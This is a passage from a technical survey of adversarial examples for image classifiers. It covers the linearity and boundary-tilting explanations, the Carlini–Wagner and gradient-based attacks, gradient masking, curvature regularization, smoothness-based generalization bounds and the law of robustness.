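Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single step along the tangent usually produces an adversarial example, which should rarely happen if such examples lay in tiny scattered pockets. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the fast gradient sign method gave a softmax classifier with no hidden layers an error rate of 99.9 per cent, and a maxout network 89.4 per cent. The maxout network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6 per cent. A change of 0.25 is large, but the digits stay readable because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. On CIFAR-10, a step of 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87 per cent.

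They also moved one image of a 4 along its attack direction and plotted all ten logits. The logits formed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over long stretches of the line. This result comes from only one image on one network, but it shows a broad adversarial region rather than the isolated points that the pocket theory predicts.

Averaging several networks leaves them vulnerable, though it should help if the errors came from random quirks in each network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged them. An attack on the whole ensemble raised its error rate to 91.1 per cent, and an attack computed from one member still raised it to 87.9 per cent. The networks must therefore be steep in similar directions.

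Adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained on different data, though less reliably. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. The smallest perturbations that fooled one network caused error rates of only 6 to 8 per cent on the other. Enlarging the perturbations to an average of 0.1 per pixel raised these rates to 43 per cent on one network and 27 per cent on the other, while random noise of that size caused error rates below 3 per cent. The two networks evidently share adversarial directions, but their boundaries lie at different distances along them.

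Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, so they make the same mistakes. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested two other classifiers on them. When both the maxout network and a softmax classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre, the figure was 54.3 per cent. Random choice among nine wrong digits would give about 11 per cent. The difference between the two classifiers supports the linear account, but part of the agreement in both cases could be because some digits, such as 4 and 9, look alike.

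### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, agree that a flat boundary can produce adversarial examples but deny that linearity explains them. They point out that the classifier's score and the change an attack can cause in it both grow with the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels per side and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that seeks a large margin, to tell 3s from 7s. The L2 perturbation needed to fool it on 99 per cent of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the side length, so the change per pixel stayed about the same.

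They also built a classification problem with 10,000-pixel images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier, an SVM, learns to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. Following its gradient turns a black half grey and then white, so the image becomes a genuine member of the other class.

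Their own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting a boundary towards a direction of little variation changes few labels but moves the boundary close to all the data. The earlier classifier with w = (0.1, 0.9) is an extreme case, because its data do not vary vertically at all. Tanay and Griffin calculate the effect for Gaussian data with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2 per cent of the labels but reduces a typical point's distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

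To see when training produces such a tilt, they trained SVMs on 3s and 7s at seven regularization strengths and measured the angle between the weights and the line joining the average 3 and the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees at the strongest setting and 83 degrees at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. Below that strength, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the adversarial perturbations became smaller and began to look like noise. Overfitting and vulnerability therefore increased together in this experiment, as expected from the smoothness argument.

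However, the same paper contains a counterexample. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, test error fell slightly to 1.2 per cent, but the angle was about 86 degrees, larger than for any SVM trained on the original pixels. The regularization penalized weights on the rescaled pixels, so it allowed large weights on original pixels that hardly vary. A linear classifier can therefore generalize well and still have adversarial examples very close to its data.

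The linear explanation still accounts for how attacks work, since following the tangent often leads to a nearby label change, and this requires no curvature. It does not predict which classifiers are vulnerable, because that depends on how steep they are, relative to their margins, in directions where the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesize that deep networks have boundaries tilted in this way. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would leave adversarial examples closer to the data manifold.

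### Using the tangent more than once

A single-step attack uses the gradient at the original image. Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient after each small step, so it can follow a curved function. DeepFool also recomputes the gradient but does not confine the perturbation to a ball of fixed size. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the attack treats the network as linear, calculates the nearest point where the label would change, moves towards it, and repeats until the label actually changes.

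Suppose the margin at distance t along some line is 2 − 5t + 2t², and the label changes where the margin reaches zero. The tangent at t = 0 reaches zero at t = 0.4, but the margin there is still 0.32. The tangent at 0.4 reaches zero at 0.494, and the next tangent reaches zero at almost exactly 0.5, where the margin is zero. The later steps are needed only because the function is curved, so the difference between the one-step and many-step distances gives a rough measure of curvature.

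### The Carlini–Wagner attacks

A gradient sign step fixes the ball and asks whether the label changes inside it. Carlini and Wagner instead look for the smallest ball that contains a chosen wrong label t. Their L2 attack minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ),

where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ), and Zᵢ is the logit of class i. With κ = 0, the second term is positive as long as some other class outranks t, and zero once t has the highest logit. From then on, only the distance term matters, and the optimizer shortens the perturbation. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by κ, which gives a more confident mistake.

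The pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them would create flat regions where the optimizer gets stuck, so Carlini and Wagner write

δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ

and optimize w. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid image.

The constant c has to balance the two terms. If it is too small, the optimizer stays near x and never reaches the target label, and if it is too large, the optimizer reaches the label but at an image unnecessarily far from x. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found worse solutions. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. It also starts from several random points near x, because gradient descent can stop at a local minimum.

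The L0 and L∞ norms need different procedures because neither gives useful gradients. For L0, the attack runs the L2 version, uses the gradient to find the changed pixel that contributes least, and freezes that pixel at its original value. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so reducing it directly makes the optimizer alternate between two pixels whose changes are nearly equal. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change above a threshold τ, and lower τ by a tenth each time all the changes are below it.

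On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack found the nearest wrong label at an average distance of 0.17, while DeepFool gave 0.85. Judged by DeepFool alone, the network would have seemed five times as robust as it did under the stronger attack.

The results for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, show how much the choice of target matters. All three attacks in the table use L∞ distance, and the sign methods search for the smallest ε that works.

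| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Repeated sign steps | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A step along the tangent at the image is enough to reach some wrong label, but it almost never reaches a chosen target label, even when the step is longer. In a linear classifier, a long enough step in this direction would usually reach the target. The jump from 2 to 99 per cent therefore suggests that the logits bend considerably along the path to most labels, and that the straight lines Goodfellow and colleagues describe occur only in some directions.

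### Straight logits and bent probabilities

Carlini and Wagner also measured how the target logit changes along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation between the logit and the position on the line was above 0.9.

This shows that the logit rises fairly steadily, but it could still curve. For example, t² has a correlation of 0.97 with t on the interval from 0 to 1, although its slope starts at zero and keeps growing. So even with a correlation of 0.9, the tangent at the image could give a seriously wrong estimate of the distance.

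The softmax probability of the target has a very different shape, nearly flat at first and then steep. An attack objective based on this probability had an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, at the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. Softmax alone can produce this increase, even when the logits are linear. With two classes, if the target's probability is p, its slope is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit difference. If the logit difference falls with a constant slope of 2 from a margin of about 14.6, the probability has a slope of 2⁻²⁰ at the start and 2⁻¹ at the boundary.

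This makes c very hard to choose. An attack on the probability needs a c of around a million to move away from the original image, but that value is far too large once the gradient has grown. The slope of a logit difference stays similar throughout the attack. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives, and the best found adversarial examples about three times closer to the original images than the worst did.

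### Why defensive distillation looked flat

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had proposed a defence called defensive distillation, which made networks look flat in this way. It divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. A first network is trained at a high temperature and then used to label the training images with its probabilities. A second network of the same size is trained on these probabilities at the same temperature, then classifies new images with T set back to 1.

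During training, the division makes the probabilities less extreme, so the second network learns larger logits. Carlini and Wagner found that training at T = 100 raised the average L1 norm of the logits from 5.8 to 482. Without the division, these logits give the predicted class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On MNIST, the success rate of the attack that Papernot and colleagues used fell from 91 per cent at T = 1 to 24 per cent at T = 5 and 0.5 per cent at T = 100.

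Scaling up all logits by the same factor does not move the boundary between classes, so it should not stop an attack that works on logit differences. All three Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded on 100 per cent of images. On MNIST, the average distance to the adversarial examples had a correlation of only −0.05 with distillation temperature. Distillation may have had a small effect, since the average L2 distance to a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but this was far from the near-immunity seen with earlier attacks.

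Dividing the logits by T again before computing the loss also restored the L-BFGS attack. The fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why, so rounding may not be the only reason the attacks failed.

They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients, by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and raising κ until that network misclassified them with very high confidence. All of these examples also fooled the distilled network at κ = 40, while κ = 20 was enough for a second ordinary network. Testing for transfer is a useful check on any defence, because hiding the gradient does not remove adversarial examples that an attacker can find using another network.

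### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples remain nearby but the input gradients are too small or misleading for an attack to use. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists several causes. A defence may contain a step that has no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so the gradient changes with every run, or the gradient may shrink towards zero or grow out of control as it passes through many operations.

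The survey reports that a major machine learning conference accepted such defences from several groups in 2018. Shortly after the decisions, Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that these defences relied on gradient masking and that attackers could circumvent them. The standard ways to do so are to replace a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and to average the gradient over many random runs.

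Adversarial training can also produce gradient masking if the attack used in training is weak. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on single-step adversarial examples, and its error rate under the same attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Examples made for the undefended network gave the new one a slightly higher error rate, 19.6 per cent. An attack with full access to a network should do at least as well as one designed for a different network, so this difference suggests that the new network's gradients had become slightly misleading. Wiyatno and colleagues report that later work found gradient masking in networks trained this way.

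### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on single-step examples only has to be right where the step lands. Suppose the ball has radius 0.1 and the margin at distance t along the attack direction is

1 − 600t(0.1 − t).

At the image, the margin is 1 and its slope is −60, so the tangent predicts a margin of −5 at the edge of the ball. The true margin at the edge is 1, and the training loss there is as low as on the clean image. But the label changes at t ≈ 0.02, and the margin is −0.5 halfway to the edge. An attack with steps of 0.02 finds a wrong label on its second step, while single-step training measures the loss only at the edge and so doesn't correct the error.

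Real networks can learn functions like this suddenly. In 2020 Eric Wong and colleagues showed that single-step training with random starting points can rival much slower multi-step training, but that it sometimes collapses. Accuracy under a multi-step attack drops to near zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. They called this catastrophic overfitting, because the network has overfitted to the weaker, single-step attack. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion linked the collapse to a loss of local linearity. Before the collapse, the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby had similar directions, but afterwards they were almost unrelated. To prevent this, they added a penalty that keeps the two gradients aligned.

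A penalty on the gradient at the image would also discourage the function in the example, since its slope there is 60. Single-step training acts like such a penalty only when the tangent is accurate over the whole step. At larger ε, making the tangent inaccurate can reduce the single-step training loss.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Multi-step training has the opposite effect on curvature, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, showed by measuring it directly. They took ResNet-18 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and trained them for 10 or 20 more passes through the data on DeepFool examples. Before and after, they estimated the curvature of the loss with respect to the input at 100 test images. Because these are ReLU networks, they compared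 gradients a finite distance apart:

(∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x))/h,

where ℓ is the loss, z a direction, and h the distance. Curvature was high in only a few directions, and the extra training reduced it strongly.

Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network agree with this measurement. The table gives accuracy when no pixel may change by more than 4/255.

| Network | One sign step | DeepFool | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
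|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, the single-step attack missed adversarial examples for more than a third of the images. Afterwards, it did nearly as well as the twenty-step attack, so the tangent had become a good approximation throughout the ball.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also calculate how curvature affects the distance to the nearest adversarial example, assuming that the loss is quadratic near x. Let a be the amount by which the loss must rise to change the label, g the L2 norm of its gradient, and ν > 0 its greatest curvature in any direction. The distance is then at least

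(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νa/g²) − 1),

and exactly this if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With a = 1 and g = 1, the distance is 1 when there is almost no curvature, 0.5 at ν = 4, and 0.2 at ν = 40. The slope at the image is the same in all three cases. The alignment between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature, where 1 is perfect, was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it. Even at 0.43, the paper's upper bound for ν = 4 is only 0.61, so the two bounds stay close together.

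They present their results as evidence against the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are "too linear". The two claims are partly compatible, because one is about slope and the other about curvature. Curvature in the wrong direction brings an adversarial example closer, even where a linear function already has one nearby. The claims conflict over the remedy. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that more nonlinear models would resist attacks, but every model they built with enough quadratic units to resist them had a high training error.

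The measurements also leave some doubt about whether the logits became straighter, because some of the reported drop in the loss's curvature may come from smaller logit slopes. Suppose there are two classes, the logit difference is linear with gradient w, and the correct class has probability p. The loss still has curvature p(1 − p)‖w‖² along w, so halving every logit slope at a fixed p would cut the curvature to a quarter without making the logits any straighter. In this linear case, the loss gradient also aligns perfectly with the direction of greatest curvature, so the rise in alignment to 0.90 is consistent with most of the remaining curvature coming from the softmax.

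### Training for low curvature directly

Adversarial training changes many things at once, so lower curvature could be a side effect of whatever makes the network robust. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained without adversarial examples and penalized only curvature. Their method, CURE, adds to the training loss the squared difference between the gradient at x and the gradient a short distance away, in directions where curvature tends to be high. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacked figures use 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

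| Network and test images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE's accuracy under attack is more than four fifths that of adversarial training, so low curvature probably accounts for much of the robustness of adversarially trained networks. These accuracies are upper bounds, and a stronger attack might change the comparison. Both methods also substantially lower clean accuracy.

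*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which, late in training, robust accuracy falls on test images while still rising on training images.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses local linearity regularization, which searches the ball for the point where the loss differs most from its tangent and penalizes that difference, γ. The paper reports the best robust accuracy of its time on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, and training on ImageNet was five times faster than adversarial training. The networks also lost accuracy more gradually as the attacks grew stronger.

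The paper argues that reducing γ and the clean loss is enough to reduce the adversarial loss, even without a separate penalty on slope. This follows from the fact that the loss can't be negative. Let s be ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the most that the tangent can rise or fall inside the ball. Where the tangent falls by s, the true loss is at most ℓ(x) − s + γ. Since this can't be below zero, s is at most ℓ(x) + γ. The true loss anywhere in the ball is at most ℓ(x) + s + γ, and therefore

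max ℓ(x + δ) ≤ 2(ℓ(x) + γ).

With cross-entropy, a loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 means the correct class has a probability above one half. A network with a clean loss of 0.05 therefore labels the entire ball correctly if γ is below about 0.29. In practice γ comes from a search that can miss the worst point, so a low measured value does not prove robustness. A small gradient at x does not give a comparable bound by itself, because the function can bend elsewhere in the ball, as the curve 2 − 50t² does.

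## Theorems that derive generalization from smoothness

Small slopes near the training points limit how much a perturbation can change the classifier's output there, but they don't by themselves guarantee accuracy on new inputs. Generalization bounds are theorems that limit how far the error on new examples can exceed the training error. They hold with high probability over the choice of training set, assuming that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. In several of these theorems, the limit shrinks as the classifier becomes smoother relative to its margins. Below, n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input coordinates.

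### Linear classifiers

Smoothness and generalization are most closely linked in linear classifiers. Suppose there are two classes, the logit difference is w·x, every training point has a margin of at least γ, and no input has an L2 length above B. Then, with high probability,

test error ≤ about B‖w‖₂/(γ√n),

where "about" hides constants, logarithmic factors and a small term for an unlucky sample. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky prove a theorem whose one-layer case gives this bound. They trace the idea of large margins to Vladimir Vapnik's work of 1982 and the first rigorous bounds to John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues in 1998.

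The L2 distance to the boundary is γ/‖w‖₂, so a smaller weight norm at a fixed margin γ moves the boundary away from the data and lowers the bound. For w = (3, −4) and a margin of 2, the distance is 0.4. With 10,000 training examples of norm at most 1, the bound is 1/(0.4 × 100), or 2.5 per cent. Halving the weights at the same margin would double the distance and halve the bound.

The number of coordinates does not appear in the bound. Copying each pixel into a block of four, as in the earlier example, halves the L2 norm of the weights and doubles the L2 norm of every input, so the bound stays the same. The bound is also the same for w = (5, 0) and w = (3, −4), although these two classifiers differ in L∞ robustness.

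### Cutting the input space into cells

The linear bound relies on the fact that linear classifiers have few ways to fit data. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, prove a bound that applies to any kind of classifier. They cut the space of labelled inputs into K cells without looking at the training set. A learning algorithm is robust in their sense if the classifier's loss on a training example differs by at most ε from its loss on any other example in the same cell. If the loss never exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

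|test loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The proof compares each new example with a training example in the same cell, which adds at most ε to the error. The remaining error arises because the share of training examples in a cell differs from the cell's true probability. Summed over the K cells, these differences are of order √(K/n), as with n throws of a K-sided die.

A smooth classifier satisfies the condition with fairly large cells. If the loss changes by at most c per unit of distance, cells of diameter γ give ε = cγ. Making the cells smaller lowers ε but raises K. If the loss counts errors and no label changes within distance γ of any training point, cells of diameter γ give ε = 0. Robustness at the training points therefore implies a small generalization gap if n is much larger than K.

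The theorem bounds only the gap between training and test error, and this gap is also small for a classifier that gives every input the same label. That classifier needs only one cell per class, so with ten classes and 60,000 examples the bound is 1.8 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

According to *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022), researchers have applied the theorem to methods from support vector machines to facial recognition, partly because the role of ε is intuitive. The number of cells is a much bigger problem. The table shows the square-root term for an error-counting loss, ten classes, 60,000 examples and cells of side 0.1, with every coordinate between 0 and 1.

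| Input coordinates | Cells, counting labels | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 1.5 |
| 784 | 10^785 | about 10^390 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless with four or more coordinates. MNIST images have 784 pixels, which gives 10^784 cells for the images alone, but there are only 60,000 training images. Even these cells are too big for L2 robustness. A cube of side 0.1 in 784 dimensions has a diagonal of 2.8, while the Carlini–Wagner attack reached a random wrong label on MNIST at an average distance of 1.76.

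*Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) attributes the looseness of such bounds to covering numbers. A set's covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover it. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) reports that later work reduced the square-root term but left the role of ε unchanged.

### Counting cells on the data manifold

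Almost all of the 10^784 cells contain no digits. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, therefore count only the cells needed to cover the data manifold. If the manifold has k dimensions, balls of radius ρ can cover it in at most (C/ρ)^k pieces, where C depends on its size and shape. With N classes and no label change within distance γ of any training point, the generalization gap is at most

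√(ln 2 · N · 2^(k+1) · C^k / (γ^k · n)),

plus a small sampling term.

This bound no longer depends on the number of pixels, but the manifold dimension k now appears as an exponent. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites estimates that put the effective dimension of MNIST slightly above 10. With k = 10, ten classes, C = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound for 60,000 examples is about 16, which is still useless. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.5 billion examples. Halving γ makes the bound 32 times larger, whereas the linear bound only doubles when the distance to the boundary halves.

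The difference comes from how much each training point constrains the rest of the function. A linear classifier uses the same weights everywhere, so a training point constrains the labels it assigns even to distant points. Smoothness alone leaves a function almost unconstrained far from the training points, so the training set has to cover the whole manifold.

The theorem also requires robustness only along the data manifold, not throughout a norm ball, because new examples lie on the manifold too. Steep slopes off the manifold therefore do not affect the bound. For the earlier classifier with w = (0.1, 0.9), the bound can use the distance of 1 to the label change along the data axis rather than the distance of 0.11 to the nearest adversarial example.

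To connect γ with the network's slopes, Sokolić and colleagues use the Jacobian J and its spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch the L2 length of a vector. For a training point with logit margin m, their result should read

γ ≥ m/(√2 · S),

where S can be any of the following, from the tightest to the loosest:

1. the largest spectral norm of J within distance γ of the point;
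2. the largest spectral norm of J anywhere in the convex hull of the inputs;
3. the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices;
4. the product of their Frobenius norms, each the square root of the sum of squared weights.

The printed formula multiplies m by √2, which gives twice the correct distance. For a network that returns its two inputs as logits, the point (1, 0) has margin 1 and S = 1. The nearest label change is at distance 0.71, but the printed formula gives 1.41.

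The choice of S matters a great deal in deep networks. If a network has ten layers, each with a 100 by 100 weight matrix that preserves lengths, the product of the spectral norms is 1, while the product of the Frobenius norms is 10 billion. Weight decay limits the Frobenius norms, so it controls only the loosest of the four. Sokolić and colleagues conclude that the network's slopes near the training points are the right thing to control, whatever its depth or width.

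### Products of layer norms

Bartlett and colleagues avoid the cells by counting networks instead of regions of input space. For every network and every γ > 0 at once, they prove that

test error ≤ (share of training points with margin at most γ) + about BR/(γ√n).

This bound has the same form as the linear bound, with R in place of the weight norm. R is the product of the layers' spectral norms times a correction factor, which depends on how far each layer's weights are from a reference matrix chosen in advance. For example, for ten identity layers of width 100, the product of norms is 1, but the correction factor is about 3,200 if the reference matrices are zero, and 0 if they are identity matrices.

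The product comes from the way the proof counts networks. The proof replaces each layer's weights with the nearest entry in a finite list and bounds how much the output can change. Each later layer can multiply an error from an earlier one by up to that later layer's spectral norm, so the bound contains a product of spectral norms.

Dividing by γ makes the bound independent of the scale of the logits, as the safe radius m/L is. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using margins without the norms would be invalid, because rescaling the weights can increase the margins.

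A bound that depends only on a network's size cannot explain why the network generalizes, because the same network can also fit random labels. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked much the same, but when divided by the network's spectral complexity R and the size of the inputs, they were clearly larger for the true labels. This comparison between training runs does not show that the bound itself is below 1.

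They also found that images with low margins were more sensitive to noise. Uniform noise of size 0.15 changed 5.86 per cent of the labels among the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins, and 0.04 per cent among images with high margins. Because the noise was random, this result is only weak evidence about worst-case perturbations.

### Why the product overstates the slope

The product of spectral norms equals the network's slope only if the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer swaps these factors. The product of the norms is 100, but positive inputs come out unchanged, so the slope there is 1. ReLU units that are off reduce the slope further because they output zero.

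These effects compound with depth. If each layer's factor is twice the actual stretching, the product is 256 times too large after eight layers and about a million times too large after twenty. This compounding can explain why the AlexNet product of about 800,000 is so far above the slopes that researchers measure near images.

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, calculate upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant in a ball around one input, ignoring units that cannot turn on anywhere in the ball. For large image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG-16, these bounds give robustness guarantees that are orders of magnitude better than those from the product. The calculation certifies robustness but does not bound test error.

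A smaller measured slope also cannot simply replace the product of spectral norms in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. They consider all ReLU networks for which this product is at most r, and measure how well the best of them can match random signs on the training inputs. This ability grows at least in proportion to r, because some networks in the class do have slope r. A better bound for a particular trained network has to use some property other than its layer norms.

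### Units that stay off

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, use the pattern of inactive units for this purpose. Suppose a ReLU unit has weights (3, −4) and receives a total input of −2 at some point. No L2 perturbation shorter than 0.4 can turn it on. Within that distance, the network behaves as if the unit did not exist, so one can leave its rows and columns out of the weight matrices before calculating the norms.

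The resulting property, sparse local Lipschitzness, specifies a set of units that must stay off, a radius within which they stay off, and a limit on the slope within that radius. Requiring more units to stay off lowers the limit on the slope but also shrinks the radius. In a network trained on MNIST, at most half of the units in each layer were active for any test image. In typical settings, the reduced matrices gave a Lipschitz constant two to three times smaller than the global one.

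To derive a generalization bound, Muthukumar and Sulam apply the same idea to changes in the weights, because the bound compares the trained network with others close to it. It limits the worst loss in an L2 ball around new inputs, so it concerns robust rather than clean accuracy. The radius ν of the ball adds a term of order ν/n, where earlier bounds had ν/√n. With 60,000 examples, the new term is 245 times smaller, ignoring constants. The gain in slope is only a factor of two or three, which removes a small part of the roughly fortyfold looseness that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured.

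### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke ask a different question, namely how many parameters a model needs in order to fit its training data smoothly. Classically, fitting n labels takes about n parameters. They prove that fitting noisy labels smoothly in d dimensions takes about nd. More precisely, a model with p parameters that fits the labels better than the noise level must have an L2 Lipschitz constant of at least order

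√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the quality of the fit. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not enormous.
2. The input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on almost all inputs. Suitably scaled Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
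3. The inputs do not fully determine the labels, and the model's squared training error is below the variance of this noise.

A simplified version of the proof shows where nd comes from. It considers one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and labels chosen by coin tosses between 1 and −1. The function is nearly constant on most inputs, so at least one of these two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²), and the chance of fitting all n labels is about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

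CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10^8. The formula gives a Lipschitz constant of at least about 4 for a model with 10 million parameters, and at least about 1 for a model with 150 million. These figures ignore the constants and treat every coordinate as a separate dimension. If the effective dimension were 40, an estimate that Bubeck and Sellke cite for ImageNet, nd would be only 2 million, and 10 million parameters would be more than enough to bring the bound down to 1.

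They make a similar comparison for MNIST and call it highly speculative. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust test accuracy rose from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at around 3 million. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. That is closer to the experimental results than the classical estimate of tens of thousands, but the range of dimensions is wide. The experiments also measured L∞ robustness on test images, while the theorem is about L2 slopes and training error.

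The result depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for general distributions, on the order of n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives the lower bound for general bounded distributions as order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 this is 1.004, so it rules out almost nothing. The same paper reports that Das and colleagues have extended the law from squared error to common classification losses.

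The law explains why a small model may be unable to fit noisy data smoothly, but a large model that fits the data smoothly may still fail to generalize. A construction adapted from Bubeck and Sellke shows this. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere of radius 1 are almost always more than 1 apart. The function has a bump at each training point, which starts at the label's value, 1 or −1, and falls linearly to zero at distance 0.5. The bumps don't overlap, so the slope never exceeds 2, and no perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes the sign at any training point. But a new point almost never lands on a bump, so the function almost always returns zero on new data, whatever the label.

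### Why good generalization does not require smoothness

A small upper bound guarantees a small error, but a large bound is compatible with either a small or a large error. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that bounds that hold for a whole class of functions at once can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

The discrepancy can be large even for the linear bound. In the example with w = (0.1, 0.9), if every data point is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), the classifier labels all new data correctly even when the second weight is changed to any other value v. With 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.09 at v = 0.9, 0.9 at v = 9, and 9 at v = 90, where the nearest adversarial example is only 0.001 away. Tanay and Griffin's SVM, trained on rescaled pixels, is a less artificial case.

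Xu and Mannor prove that a learning algorithm generalizes if and only if it is "weakly robust", and conclude that robustness is essential to learning. This seems to contradict the point above, but weak robustness does not depend on the distance between inputs. It requires only that, as the training set grows, the average loss on almost any test set of the same size exceeds the average training loss by an amount that shrinks to zero. The classifier with v = 90 satisfies this condition.

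## Training experiments on whether smoothing a network improves test accuracy

A classifier can generalize well without being smooth, but smoothing a network during training might still improve its accuracy on new images. Researchers have tested this by training networks with and without a smoothing method and comparing their errors on unmodified test images. In these experiments, smoothing mostly reduced the error on handwritten digits and mostly increased it on photographs.

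### Gains on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with dropout, which switches off random units during training. When they added adversarial training, with half the loss still coming from clean images, the test error fell from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent.

They then enlarged each layer from 240 to 1,600 units. They also used the error on attacked validation digits to decide when to stop training, because the error on clean ones had become too flat to be useful. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14 per cent. With it, four runs had test errors of 0.77 per cent and a fifth had 0.83 per cent, for an average of 0.782 per cent.

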